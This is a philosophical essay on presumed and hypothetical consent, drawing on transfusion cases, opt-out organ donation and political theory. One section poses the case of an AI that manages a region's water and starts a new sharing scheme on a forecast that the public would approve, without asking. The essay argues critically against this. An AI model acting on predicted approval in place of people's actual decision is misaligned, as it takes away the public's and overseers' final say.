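# Presumed and hypothetical consent as precedents for AI that acts on predicted verdicts

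## What it means to act on consent that nobody gave

Presumed consent and hypothetical consent are two justifications for doing something to people without asking them. Someone who relies on presumed consent assumes that a person who has not objected is willing. Someone who relies on hypothetical consent claims that the person would have agreed if asked. Medicine uses both. Some countries allow surgeons to take organs from dead people who never registered an objection, and hospitals treat unconscious patients and sometimes enrol them in experiments.

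The standard example is a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's permission for a transfusion, and this patient cannot give it. Hardly anyone thinks they should let her die, but it is less clear why treating her is permissible. It may be enough that the transfusion will do her good, or it may matter that she would have agreed to it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares her with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing transfusions. Survival would be just as good for the second patient, and neither woman has said anything. Enoch is confident that the two cases differ morally, but is unsure whether the difference is large enough to forbid the second transfusion. The natural way to describe the difference is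 that only the first patient would have agreed.

### Actual consent and informed consent

Actual consent is permission that a person gives in words, in writing or by a recognised sign. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* gives the example of someone late for a flight who asks to take your car. If you agree, you remove the borrower's duty to you to leave the car alone. Taking it could still be wrong on balance, say because the trip is unimportant and your family needs to drive, but it no longer violates your right. Consent also distinguishes a gift from a theft, and a football tackle from a battery. Philosophers call this a normative power, meaning an ability to change, by one's own act, what other people may do. Consent that nobody gave is puzzling because such a power seems to have no effect until somebody uses it. Enoch illustrates the worry by pointing out that nobody gives medals to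 runners who would have won under other conditions.

Informed consent also requires that the patient have the relevant information, understand it, choose voluntarily, and be mentally capable of making the decision. As the philosopher Nir Eyal states the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a capable adult's refusal of a substantial intervention stands even if her physicians recommend the intervention, other people would benefit from it, and she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind.

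For most of the history of medicine, according to the philosopher O'Shea, physicians were not expected to get a competent patient's informed consent before treatment. One Hippocratic text even advised them to conceal most things from the patient. The reference article *Informed Consent* reports that American courts first recognised a need for consent to treatment in 1914, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, and a duty to inform the patient only in 1957, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford*. In research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to the Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential".

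The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects patients, who usually know and care more about their own good than a doctor does. If protection were the only reason, anyone who could judge a patient's good more reliably than she can would not need to ask her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that may one day arise, in which patients refuse treatments that reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. But the law already upholds a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion, even at the risk of death. That refusal does not protect the patient's health, so since the 1970s most writers have appealed to autonomy, a person's rule over her own life. Autonomy does not explain every case either. A surgeon who secretly adds an experimental procedure while a patient is under anaesthesia gravely wrongs her, although she was not doing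 or deciding anything at the time that the surgeon could have obstructed.

The consent requirement also varies in strength. A nurse drawing blood does not have to explain the risks of a clean needle to every patient, and American regulations let review boards waive consent for some minimal-risk research. The case for a full consent procedure is stronger when the intervention is riskier, more controversial or more value-laden, and when an unsupervised practitioner has conflicting interests.

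### The kinds of consent without a yes

*Tacit consent* is actual consent that a person gives by staying silent when everyone knows that silence counts as agreement and objecting is easy. In the best-known example, from the political philosopher A. John Simmons, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. Two of Simmons's conditions, as Edward reports in *Unintentional Consent*, are that the members have a reasonable period in which to object and a reasonably easy way to do so. Because tacit consent rests on the person's act of staying silent, a member who privately loathes the new time has still agreed to it.

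Edward then changes the story so that one member is daydreaming and misses the announcement. Simmons holds that nobody can consent unintentionally, but Edward thinks the daydreamer has consented, because the daydreamer was responsible for listening. The disagreement matters in practice when a government treats the silence of millions as an answer, since some of them will have missed the question, and not always through their own fault.

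*Presumed consent* means acting on a guess that a person who has not objected is willing. A hospital that tests all incoming patients for HIV unless they ask it not to is presuming their consent, at least if it has not made sure that they know about the policy. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, imagines a population in which 99 per cent of people have signed up as organ donors. A surgeon who relies on those odds and removes organs from a body without checking the register will be right 99 times in a hundred, but Saunders still calls the surgeon irresponsible.

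Part of the dispute over presumed consent is about what people are presuming. They might mean that the patient has presumably consented already. Critics call that a fiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, since not carrying a written refusal is no evidence of a decision. Or they might mean that the patient would presumably have consented if she had been able to, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is different. This avoids the fiction but makes presumed consent a prediction. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, takes the stricter view that consent is not a mental attitude, so there is nothing to presume. A person has consented or has not, whatever she feels about the use of her organs.

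*Deemed consent* is the legal form of presumed consent, in which a statute treats a person who has not objected as having consented. England adopted it for organ donation in May 2020, so an adult who dies without having recorded a decision now counts, with some exceptions, as having agreed. The legal status is the same whether the person stayed silent on purpose or had never heard of the law. This matters in England because, as Saunders notes, critics think the coronavirus pandemic overshadowed the change and left much of the public unaware of it.

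*Hypothetical consent* is the consent a person would give under stated conditions. The transfusion patient would agree if she were conscious. Enoch also describes a man about to step onto an unstable bridge. A bystander who doesn't share his language has to hold him back by force. The man resists, but he would accept the restraint if he knew about the bridge. Both cases rest on a guess about the person, and the conditions affect whether that guess reflects the person's own values. Imagining the patient awake leaves her values unchanged, but imagining someone fully rational may replace theirs. A claim that all rational citizens would accept the state's authority can therefore turn out to describe the reasons for accepting it and little about the citizens themselves.

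In *substituted judgment*, somebody decides for an incapacitated person by asking what that person would have chosen. A daughter whose father has advanced dementia might refuse surgery on his behalf because he had always dreaded hospitals, although she herself would have chosen the operation. This too is a guess, but the person making it has known the patient for a long time. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, stresses that substituted judgment works only for people who were once competent, and only if the decision-maker knows what they would have wanted. For someone who has never been able to form a view, others cannot appeal to her consent and can only act in what they take to be her best interest.

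*Normative consent* is the philosopher David Estlund's idea that refusing consent can have no effect when the refusal would be wrong. It requires neither an act of consent nor a guess about what the person would say. In Estlund's example, from *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), a flight attendant is organising help for the injured after a crash and tells an uninjured passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe has to obey anyway, just as if he had agreed, because he ought to have agreed. Manson replies in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* (2013) that if Joe has to obey whatever he answers, then he had the duty all along and consent has nothing to do with it. Manson seems right about the word "consent". Estlund's idea is still a useful warning, because a claim about what people *would* accept can turn into a claim about what they *should* accept.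 Estlund also limits the idea, since you normally may not touch someone who refuses, even if the refusal is wrong.

*Deferred consent* means asking the patient or family, after enrolment in a study, for permission to continue. A team might enter a woman in cardiac arrest into a trial of two treatments and ask her two days later, once she is awake, whether she will stay in it. Her answer is a real act, but it settles only what the team may do from then on, not what they have already done. Gunderson, writing about later approval in general, points out that a theft does not become a loan when the owner later approves of it. Approval after the fact is closer to forgiveness. It also comes too late to protect a person who wanted to stay out of the study, because she has already been enrolled.

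### Donors who stayed silent and patients who could not speak

Governments have gone furthest in acting on silence in organ donation after death. In an opt-in system, surgeons may take organs only if the dead person, or in many places the family, has actively agreed. An opt-out system counts adults as donors unless they object. It is "soft" if the family can stop the donation and "hard" if not. Part of the case for opt-out systems is that many willing people never get round to registering. When Manson wrote, before England changed its law, only 25 per cent of people in the United Kingdom had registered as donors, while a much higher share said they were willing. Manson adds that it is easy to tell a pollster you favour donation when nothing follows from saying so. Saunders lists other arguments for opt-out laws that presume nothing about anyone's wishes, including that silence under a well-publicised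 law is tacit consent, and that the dead have weaker rights over their bodies than the living, so the absence of an objection is enough. Whichever argument a government uses, it is interpreting the silence of people who had years to state their wishes.

Doctors cannot find out which treatment for cardiac arrest or severe head injury works best without trying treatments on people who have just suffered one. Those patients are often unconscious, and there may be no time to find a relative. The United States therefore allows some emergency research without consent, under a rule called the exception from informed consent (EFIC) that requires substitute protections. The patients' silence is not evidence that they agree, because they had no chance to object. It is also harder to guess what they would want than in the transfusion case. Nearly everyone wants a doctor to save their life, but it is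 much less obvious that nearly everyone would want a trial protocol to pick their treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that emergency trials serve the participants' best interests only some of the time.

### From patients to publics

The same problem arises when we ask whether an artificial intelligence may act on its forecast of what a society would decide about a new option. Suppose a system manages a region's water during a drought and works out a way of sharing it that no council has discussed. It could wait for the region to debate the scheme and vote, or it could forecast that a large majority would approve, and begin. A forecast of what an individual or a public would decide if asked is a *predicted verdict*. Both people and machines can make one.

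Neither medical precedent fits the case exactly. The people of the region are awake and able to answer, like potential donors, but nobody has asked them, so their silence is no more informative than an unconscious patient's. A public's verdict also differs from a patient's consent because the patient gives up her own right, whereas a majority also decides for the people who voted against it.

Every case of this kind raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether the forecast is right, which investigators can check by asking people, as they have done with donors and patients. Forecasting is harder when the options are new. Gunderson doubts that anyone can predict what future generations will approve of, because cultures change, new technologies shape people's values, and nobody knows how moral and political debates will turn out. Much of this also applies, over a shorter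 period, to a living public that has not yet debated a new option.

The other question is whether correctly predicting consent is enough to justify acting on it. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Even certainty that the colleague would agree doesn't entitle you to take the book. Enoch thinks politics is often similar, since people whose government suited every policy to their deep commitments but gave them no say would still live under a dictatorship. The unconscious patient is different because she cannot have a say when the doctor must act.

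## Whether hypothetical consent can justify anything

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls looked for fair principles for a society by imagining people who choose them without knowing their own talents, tastes, ambitions or convictions. He argued that rational, self-interested people in this "original position" would agree to give everyone the largest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and to accept inequalities of wealth and power only if they benefited the worst-off. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin granted for the sake of argument that they would choose these principles, but asked why that should matter to anybody else, since nobody had actually agreed to anything and a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

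An actual agreement gives people a reason to keep it that is separate from their reasons for making it. If someone signs a contract after miscalculating what it will earn her, it is usually still fair to hold her to it. An imagined agreement adds no such reason. In Dworkin's example, a player might have accepted any number of ground rules if someone had proposed them before the game, but that does not entitle the other players to enforce those rules against him. The reasons that would have led him to accept a rule may also be good reasons for the rule, but in that case those reasons justify it, and his imagined acceptance adds nothing.

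Dworkin also describes two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. We might naturally tell him that he would have agreed to throw in such a hand if the question had come up before the game, but this is only a vivid way of saying that the proposal is obviously fair and that he resists it because he wants the money. An imagined agreement isn't always a sign of fairness, because a player might have accepted almost any rule rather than miss the game. He can reply that the rule doesn't bind him, since nobody asked him to agree to it.

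The timing of hypothetical consent also matters. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you had no idea what it was worth, and you learn on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin thinks the original position has the same fault, since the imagined choosers know much less about themselves than the people who will have to live under their principles. Brudney (1991), in *Hypothetical consent and moral force*, likewise denies that appeals to hypothetical consent by writers who apply economic analysis to law have any moral force.

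But Dworkin makes an exception for medicine. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and there is every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that fact helps to justify giving him one, even if he later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion. Unlike the owner of the painting, he would have agreed at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. This seems right, but it is unclear why the man's inclination to agree should have any force if an agreement that nobody made has none.

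### Two objections to hypothetical consent

Enoch distinguishes two objections in the literature. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until somebody uses it, so hypothetical consent is as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person.

The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work. Ask why the transfusion patient would have agreed. Presumably she wants to live, she is afraid of death, and there are people and projects she cares about. Those look like good enough reasons to treat her, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch calls this the transitivity argument. Applied to the patient, it has five steps:

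1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent to it because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

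Anyone who believes in hypothetical consent accepts step 1, so any mistake must come later. Rejecting step 2 would mean that nothing explains why she would consent. That is hard to believe, since we chose the condition "if she were conscious" because a conscious person can respond to reasons. One could reject step 3, but Enoch thinks doing so has serious drawbacks unless someone can explain why the chain breaks.

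A better reply is that the word "because" may change its meaning within the argument. If the patient would agree for a bad reason, that reason would cause her to say yes without counting in favour of the treatment, so it could not make the treatment permissible. But this reply does not help in the political case. If a citizen would accept the state's authority once he was rational, his reasons must be good ones, such as the misery of life without any state. Such reasons seem to justify the state directly.

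Someone who accepts the whole argument can still use hypothetical consent as evidence. A Christian who asks what Jesus would do may treat the answer as a reliable sign of what is right, without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Enoch reports the philosopher Tom Dougherty's suggestion that everyday cases may work the same way. For example, you may gently touch a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop, since they would presumably have agreed, but that presumed agreement may only be a sign that waking them is fine.

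The case of the Christian Scientist is a problem for this fallback. Survival would be as good for her as for the ordinary patient, so the fact that she would refuse a transfusion is not evidence that it would be bad for her. Yet her hypothetical refusal still seems to count against treating her. Enoch thinks that if it is evidence of anything, it is evidence of her deep commitments, and then we need an explanation of why those matter.

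In *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, Jeremy Waldron (1987) distinguishes theories of government by consent that are about people's will from those that are about their reasons. Rousseau, whose theory is about will, wanted the people to keep voting on their laws in person rather than through representatives. Kant, whose theory is about reasons, thought a law was just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse if asked. Enoch turns this distinction into a dilemma. If consent matters because it engages a person's will, hypothetical consent fails because she has not willed anything. If it matters because it reflects her reasons, the transitivity argument applies and the reasons alone do the justifying. A defender of hypothetical consent therefore has to find something that belongs to the actual person but does not require her to act.

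### Why her reasons for agreeing may not matter

Enoch accepts the transitivity argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He draws an analogy with the relation between the sciences. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures would make it dissolve. Suppose that some effect on an organism occurs whenever the substance dissolves, whichever structure it has. Then the substance's solubility best explains the effect, even though that solubility depends on physical structure.

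People have reasons for giving actual consent, and nobody concludes from this that their consent makes no difference. Hypothetical consent may work the same way. A patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death, enjoys life, feels a duty to her family, always obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not in cases where she would refuse, then the treatment is permissible because she would agree, whatever her reason.

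The reply works better for some imagined conditions than for others. In the case of the unstable bridge, it is enough that the man would turn back if he knew about the danger, whatever his reasons. But asking what a citizen would accept if he were rational is close to asking what there is good reason to accept. Enoch allows an exception if "rational" only means good at choosing means to one's own ends. He thinks Estlund's normative consent is especially vulnerable, because it depends on whether a person ought to consent. Hagemeier (2022) presses a similar "bypass objection", on which the facts that create a duty to consent to an authority justify the authority directly, so consent plays no part in the justification.

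Enoch admits that blocking step 5 leaves open whether hypothetical consent ever justifies anything. He also points out that consent can matter without making an act permissible. For example, you might think boxing is so bad that punching even a willing opponent is wrong, and still think punching an unwilling one is worse.

Waldron makes the same point about unconscious people. A surgeon may operate on an accident victim who would have agreed. But nobody may use an unconscious man as a punching bag, or put his face in an advertisement for sleeping pills, even if he would happily have worked as a sparring partner or a model. Doing these things to him still seems less bad than doing them to somebody who would never have agreed. Waldron does not say why the surgeon's case is different. One obvious reason is that the operation, unlike the advertisement, cannot wait until the man wakes up.

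### The five patients

The other objection, that an unused power has no effect, needs a different answer. Enoch first asks when a theorist may replace something actual with something hypothetical. Suppose you think that being red is just looking red. Then you notice that red things sometimes fail to look red in bad light, so you change your theory to say that red things are those that would look red to a normal observer in good light. Whether this is a sensible correction or a cheat depends on why you connected colours with appearances. If you cared about how things look to actual people, the new theory no longer describes what you cared about. Hypothetical water can't replace actual water for the same reason, because you wanted something to drink. So whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters.

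To find the answer, Enoch adds three patients to his original two. One is an unconscious man who is terrified of needles and would refuse the transfusion if he were awake. The other two are conscious and refuse it, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles.

Enoch thinks doctors may, and perhaps must, treat both the ordinary unconscious patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three cases. But he is sure that overriding a Christian Scientist is worse than overriding a needle-anxious patient, whether the two are awake or unconscious.

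Several simple explanations of these judgements fail. The unconscious Christian Scientist and the unconscious needle-anxious man would both refuse treatment if they were awake, so what they would say can't explain the difference between the cases. What they would say if they were fully rational can't explain it either, because we can suppose that rationality would rid him of his fear and her of her religion. Their feelings afterwards don't explain it. Her religion might forbid her to accept a transfusion but not regard having had one as a misfortune, so she could be perfectly happy when she woke up. Enoch thinks treating her would still be more troubling than treating him.

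Enoch's explanation is that the Christian Scientist's refusal is part of who she is, whereas the needle-anxious man may see his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to overcome. Enoch borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between people's desires and their desires about those desires. The Christian Scientist wants to avoid the transfusion, and she also wants to keep wanting this and to act on it. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle but may wish that he didn't, or at least that this desire would not determine what he does. Both may want to avoid the transfusion equally strongly, but giving it to her is an assault on her self. The main problem with treating him disappears when he loses consciousness, because nobody has to hold him down, while her commitment remains even when she is unconscious.

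A doctor who treats the unconscious needle-anxious man acts against a correct prediction of what he would say if he were awake. For Enoch, the relevant prediction is what a person would accept under conditions that bring out the commitments she stands by and filter out her other attitudes. Somebody then has to decide which attitudes to filter out, which may be easy with a phobia but is much harder with a political opinion. Enoch notes that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments, and he leaves the political problem aside at this point.

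Enoch also responds to the worry that the deep commitments now provide all the justification, leaving hypothetical consent with no role again. He argues that the particular commitment does not matter. If the patient were a Jehovah's Witness, her refusal would count in the same way, and the doctor need not think that either religion is right. The commitment matters because it is hers and she would act on it.

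Enoch also tries to separate hypothetical consent from deep commitments with the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as devout as any other but would give in and ask for blood if he were facing death. If this man is awake and asks for a transfusion, Enoch thinks the doctors should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch has no clear intuition about what to do then, but suspects that the case differs from those of both a steadfast believer and a non-believer. If so, hypothetical consent and deep commitments both matter. An uncertain intuition about one invented patient is weak evidence for this. But even if Enoch is wrong, a defender of hypothetical consent can get most of what she wants from deep commitments alone.

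### Non-alienation and sovereignty

So far autonomy has meant living by one's own commitments. Enoch thinks this leaves out having the last say about one's own affairs. He imagines that his daughter will not pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but it is his body and he insists. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by denying him the last say about his own dinner, even though he has no deep commitment to salt and his life story does not depend on it.

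Enoch therefore distinguishes two parts of autonomy, non-alienation (being treated in line with one's deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last say). They usually go together, but Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes how one can be present without the other. If you stop a weak-willed person from doing something he will regret, you may bring his life closer to his own values and still violate his sovereignty.

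Enoch uses this to answer the objection about unused powers. Sometimes we ask for actual consent to avoid treating people in ways that violate their commitments. Hypothetical consent can also serve this purpose, because an unconscious person still has commitments, and a doctor can respect them without hearing from her. At other times we ask because the decision belongs to the person we are asking, and then hypothetical consent is useless. If Enoch asks for the salt, the fact that he would have decided differently under better conditions does not justify refusing him. He suggests that Dworkin's remark about contracts is so persuasive because contracts are mainly about sovereignty.

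The distinction also explains his judgements about the five patients:

| Patient | Response to the transfusion | What makes treatment troubling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unconscious | Would agree | Nothing serious |
| Needle-anxious, unconscious | Would refuse | Nothing serious |
| Christian Scientist, unconscious | Would refuse | Non-alienation |
| Needle-anxious, conscious | Refuses | Sovereignty |
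| Christian Scientist, conscious | Refuses | Non-alienation and sovereignty |

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that sovereignty matters much less once a patient is unconscious. That cannot be true of unconscious people in general, because having sex with someone is worse if she is unconscious. Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent cannot make sex permissible after a person has said no. He explains that it is tremendously important that each person has the final say about sex, whereas a transfusion is for the patient's own good and the reason for giving it is very strong. That is plausible, but it means we need to know how much sovereignty matters in a given case before we can tell whether hypothetical consent is enough, and Enoch gives examples but no general rule for this.

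Respecting someone's sovereignty can also involve guesswork. If a composer has made an obvious slip in a score, a musician who corrects it may be following the composer's decision, even though it is not what she wrote. But if the composer is present and insists that the note is right, the musician can't change it and claim to be respecting her decision.

### The colleague who wants to be asked

"Hypothetical Consent Reconsidered", an unpublished paper by Pallikkathayil, describes an absent colleague who would lend you a book if you asked. This meets the usual test for hypothetical consent, but taking the book without asking still seems wrong.

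The test fails because the colleague cares about getting to decide. To imagine his answer, you have to imagine that you asked him, which gives him a decision he doesn't get in the actual case. Enoch suggests asking instead what an ideal adviser would recommend on the colleague's behalf, given what the colleague is actually like. An adviser who knew about the resentment would recommend that you leave the book where it is.

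A test of hypothetical consent is better if it requires two predictions. Suppose you want to take a colleague's book without asking. You have to predict whether he would say yes if you asked, and also whether he minds your not asking. If he has always been happy for friends to help themselves to his books, it may be fine to take one. But the fact that he would lend you the book if you asked doesn't show that he is happy for you to take it without asking.

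The example also shows a limit to Dworkin's claim that, because the bleeding man would have agreed, he lost nothing by not being consulted. The colleague would have agreed too, but he loses something because you could have waited and asked him.

### Citizens who can answer for themselves

Enoch thinks people care about both parts of autonomy in politics, and he is especially confident that they care about sovereignty. Suppose a political disagreement ends in deadlock, and one side forces its policy on the other. The winners then claim that nobody has lost any liberty, because the policy fits the losers' own deeper commitments. Enoch calls this thought "entirely ludicrous". It would be no better if the winners had a machine's forecast to prove it. He grants that fitting everyone's commitments counts in an arrangement's favour, but he concludes that theories which base the state's authority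 on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent theories by claiming less for them. She agrees that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone. If a man weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25 because you would have agreed to pay it, you don't owe him the money. He would have a right to force you to pay only if you had actually agreed. But most moral duties don't depend on actual consent. You must not harm other people, whether or not you have agreed not to, so the lack of actual consent is no objection to a theory that uses hypothetical consent to explain that duty.

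Stark separates the question of which political principles are justified from the question of who has to obey them. An American can regard the Canadian government as legitimate without being obliged to obey its laws at home. She argues that hypothetical consent can show that political principles are justified, but not that citizens must follow them or that the state may enforce them. She points out that Rawls did not make the mistake of basing the obligation on hypothetical consent. He thought a natural moral duty required people to support just institutions, and he used the original position to argue for that duty.

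Stark also replies to the complaint that hypothetical consent only draws attention to principles that are fair anyway. People who disagree about religion and morality need principles they all have reason to accept, and they can't start from a moral view that some of them reject. So they imagine a fair way of choosing principles, and the principles are just *because* people would choose them that way. This is a good answer to the poker example, where everyone could see that the proposal was fair before anyone mentioned agreement. It is less convincing when a theorist builds moral assumptions into the imagined choosers, as Stark says some do, because the more assumptions the theorist adds, the more they seem to justify the principles themselves.

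In Stark's view, justified principles do not make obedience voluntary. Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Nagel both suggested that a society comes as close as it can to being voluntary if everyone has good reason to accept its principles. Stark responds that a woman may have excellent reasons to have an operation, but if doctors perform it against her will, she has not had it voluntarily.

Waldron agrees that hypothetical consent cannot create an obligation, but he thinks it can help to make the use of state power permissible, much as it can make surgery permissible. In his view, a state may sometimes be right to force people who have no duty to obey it. Stark disagrees and argues that the state may force citizens to follow a rule only if they are already obliged to follow it.

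Even if Waldron is right about that, the surgeon is a poor model for the state, because most citizens can say what they think. Waldron warns that people often do not act on the reasons a theorist imagines for them. Some find it outrageous to treat their ideals as one way of life among many, and some cannot pursue theirs without imposing them on others. He concludes that liberals have many more real enemies than they usually pretend. A theory about what reasonable people would accept can easily leave these people out.

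Waldron also describes a more modest use for hypothetical consent, which is to rule arrangements out. If people could not have agreed to something, they have not agreed to it, whatever their ruler says. In 1681 the English writer James Tyrrell used this reasoning against the idea that a person could sell himself completely into another's power. He argued that only an absolute fool would make such a bargain, and that an absolute fool cannot make a valid one, so even a slave must still have the right to defend his life against his master.

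## Arguments for treating silence as consent to organ donation

An opt-out law treats people who never objected to donation much like people who said yes, and its defenders have given four reasons for this. First, most silent people may have been willing to donate. Second, their silence may itself have been a way of consenting. Third, they may have had a duty to agree, in which case it does not matter that they never said yes. Fourth, taking organs from the dead may not require their consent at all. The law can rest on any one of these reasons, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

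### Counting mistakes

Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, defends opt-out systems on the ground that they go against fewer people's wishes. In outline, his argument runs:

1. Nobody can ask a brain-dead person to decide anything, so the only way to respect her autonomy is to treat her body as she wished.
2. Taking organs from someone who did not want to donate is no worse than failing to take them from someone who did.
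3. So the policy that best respects autonomy is the one that goes against the fewest wishes.
4. Most people want to donate, and many of them never register.
5. So an opt-out system respects autonomy better than an opt-in system.

As MacKay explains in *Opt-out and consent* (2015), Gill supports step 1 by contrasting two ideas of respect. One forbids interfering with a person's body without her explicit permission, and the other requires treating her body as she would wish. Gill thinks the first is right for people who can speak for themselves. But applied strictly to the dead, it would leave anyone who gave no instructions unburied. This is true, although a society could require explicit permission for transplants without requiring it for funerals.

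A hypothetical group of 1,000 people who die in circumstances that allow donation shows how the remaining steps work. In this group, 700 were willing to donate and 300 were not. For simplicity, families have no say and nobody registers a wish they do not have. Under an opt-in system, 40 per cent of the willing register, so surgeons miss 420 willing donors. Under an opt-out system, 80 per cent of the unwilling object, so surgeons wrongly take organs from the other 60.

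| System | Missed donors | Wrongful removals | Total if both count equally | Total if a removal counts 7 times | Total if a removal counts 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 420 | 0 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Opt-out | 0 | 60 | 60 | 420 | 600 |

If a wrongful removal and a missed donation are equally bad, the opt-out system is much better. If a wrongful removal is more than seven times as bad, the opt-in system is better. This threshold depends heavily on how many unwilling people object. If only 20 per cent of them did, there would be 240 wrongful removals, and the opt-in system would be better if a wrongful removal were more than 1.75 times as bad as a missed donation.

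The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2. That step has some support, since people who wanted to donate had wishes too, and *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?* counts both kinds of mistake as breaches of autonomy. Pierscionek (2008), in *What is presumed when we presume consent?*, objects that any presumption in law and science is provisional, so actions based on one should be reversible, and removing an organ is not. But a missed donation is just as final once the body is buried. A better reason to doubt step 2 is that other people do not usually have to carry out our wishes about our bodies, even when they have to respect our refusals. A medical school that turns down a body someone left to it frustrates her wish but hardly violates her autonomy, as it would if it dissected her body after she had refused.

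Step 4 is a claim about what people want. In *Willing to Donate?*, a British survey of 505 people in August 2024, 78 per cent said they would definitely or probably be willing to donate, close to the national figure of 80 per cent. But Williams and Manson, in *'Take my kidneys but not my corneas'* (2022), point out that a person may be willing to give some organs but not others. Someone who would give her kidneys but not her corneas may tell a pollster that she is willing to donate, and surgeons who took both because she was silent would be mistaken. Williams and Manson also stress that a slim majority in favour is not enough. With so slim a majority, a silent person may just as easily be unaware of the law, undecided or slow to fill in forms.

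Chan, Cowling and Tipoe (2013), in *A public opinion survey*, tried to estimate both kinds of mistake for kidney donation in Hong Kong. They telephoned 802 adults and asked whether they wanted to donate, whether they had registered or told their families, and whether they would agree to donate a dead relative's kidneys. Hong Kong had an opt-in system in which families could agree on behalf of people who had not registered, and the survey compared it with a soft opt-out system. About 76 per cent wanted to donate, but fewer than 16 per cent had registered. The survey's headline projection was that soft opt-out would reduce the chance of violating a potential donor's wishes from 0.292 to 0.127. However, a calculation in the paper's discussion gives 0.216 for the opt-in system, so the improvement may be smaller.

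Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer missed donations. In the printed calculation, these fall from about 142 to about 73 among the 802 people, while unwanted donations fall only from about 32 to 28. Unwanted donations already happen under the opt-in system because families sometimes guess wrong. If the projection is right, even someone who thinks unwanted donations are far worse than missed ones has no reason to prefer opt-in. But the projection assumes that everyone who said they would opt out would do so, in a city where most willing donors had never got round to opting in.

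The rule may also change the wishes it is supposed to track. Cheung, Cheng and Wong (2018), in *Willingness for deceased organ donation under different legislative systems in Hong Kong*, interviewed 203 people and found that 28.2 per cent of those willing to donate under the opt-in system would not stay in the donor pool under an opt-out system. Most of those who turned against donation felt that the new system would force them to donate. Others moved the opposite way, and overall willingness fell only from 64.5 to 60.1 per cent, which could be chance in a sample this small. Still, a government can't assume that willingness measured under one rule will be the same under another.

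### Should the government have asked?

MacKay thinks Gill is considering the wrong moment. A donor register records the wishes of people who are alive and competent, so a government that designs one is deciding how to deal with people who can still answer a question, and not yet what to do with the brain-dead.

MacKay compares this with a surgeon, Dr Herrera, who is planning an operation on a new patient, Kim. Kim may need blood while unconscious, and many Jehovah's Witnesses live in the area. Dr Herrera should ask Kim about transfusions beforehand, and the fact that most patients accept them would be a poor excuse for not asking. MacKay concludes that respect for autonomy requires asking people in advance if asking is not unreasonably burdensome, the choice is likely to matter to them, and there is a real possibility that somebody will have to make it. He thinks organ donation meets all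 three conditions.

This is a good argument for asking people, but it does not settle what to do about those who never answer. MacKay himself would allow surgeons to take organs without consent if the dead person had clearly expressed a preference for donating and had never refused. A woman who often told her friends she wanted to be a donor could therefore become one without registering. An opt-out law also covers people who never expressed a preference, and MacKay thinks surgeons have nothing to base a decision on in those cases.

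Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, rejects MacKay's objection but also disagrees with Gill, denying that governments ought to adopt whichever policy frustrates the fewest wishes. The example above suggests one reason to agree with Zambrano. Suppose the state took organs from all 1,000 people and ignored every objection. It would go against 300 people's wishes, compared with 420 under the opt-in system. By Gill's standard, conscripting everyone's organs would respect autonomy better than asking for volunteers. Gill does not have to recommend conscription, since an opt-out system makes even fewer mistakes, but this ranking of conscription above opt-in is hard to believe. Gill could avoid it by saying that overriding a refusal is worse than missing a donor, but would then have to give up step 2.

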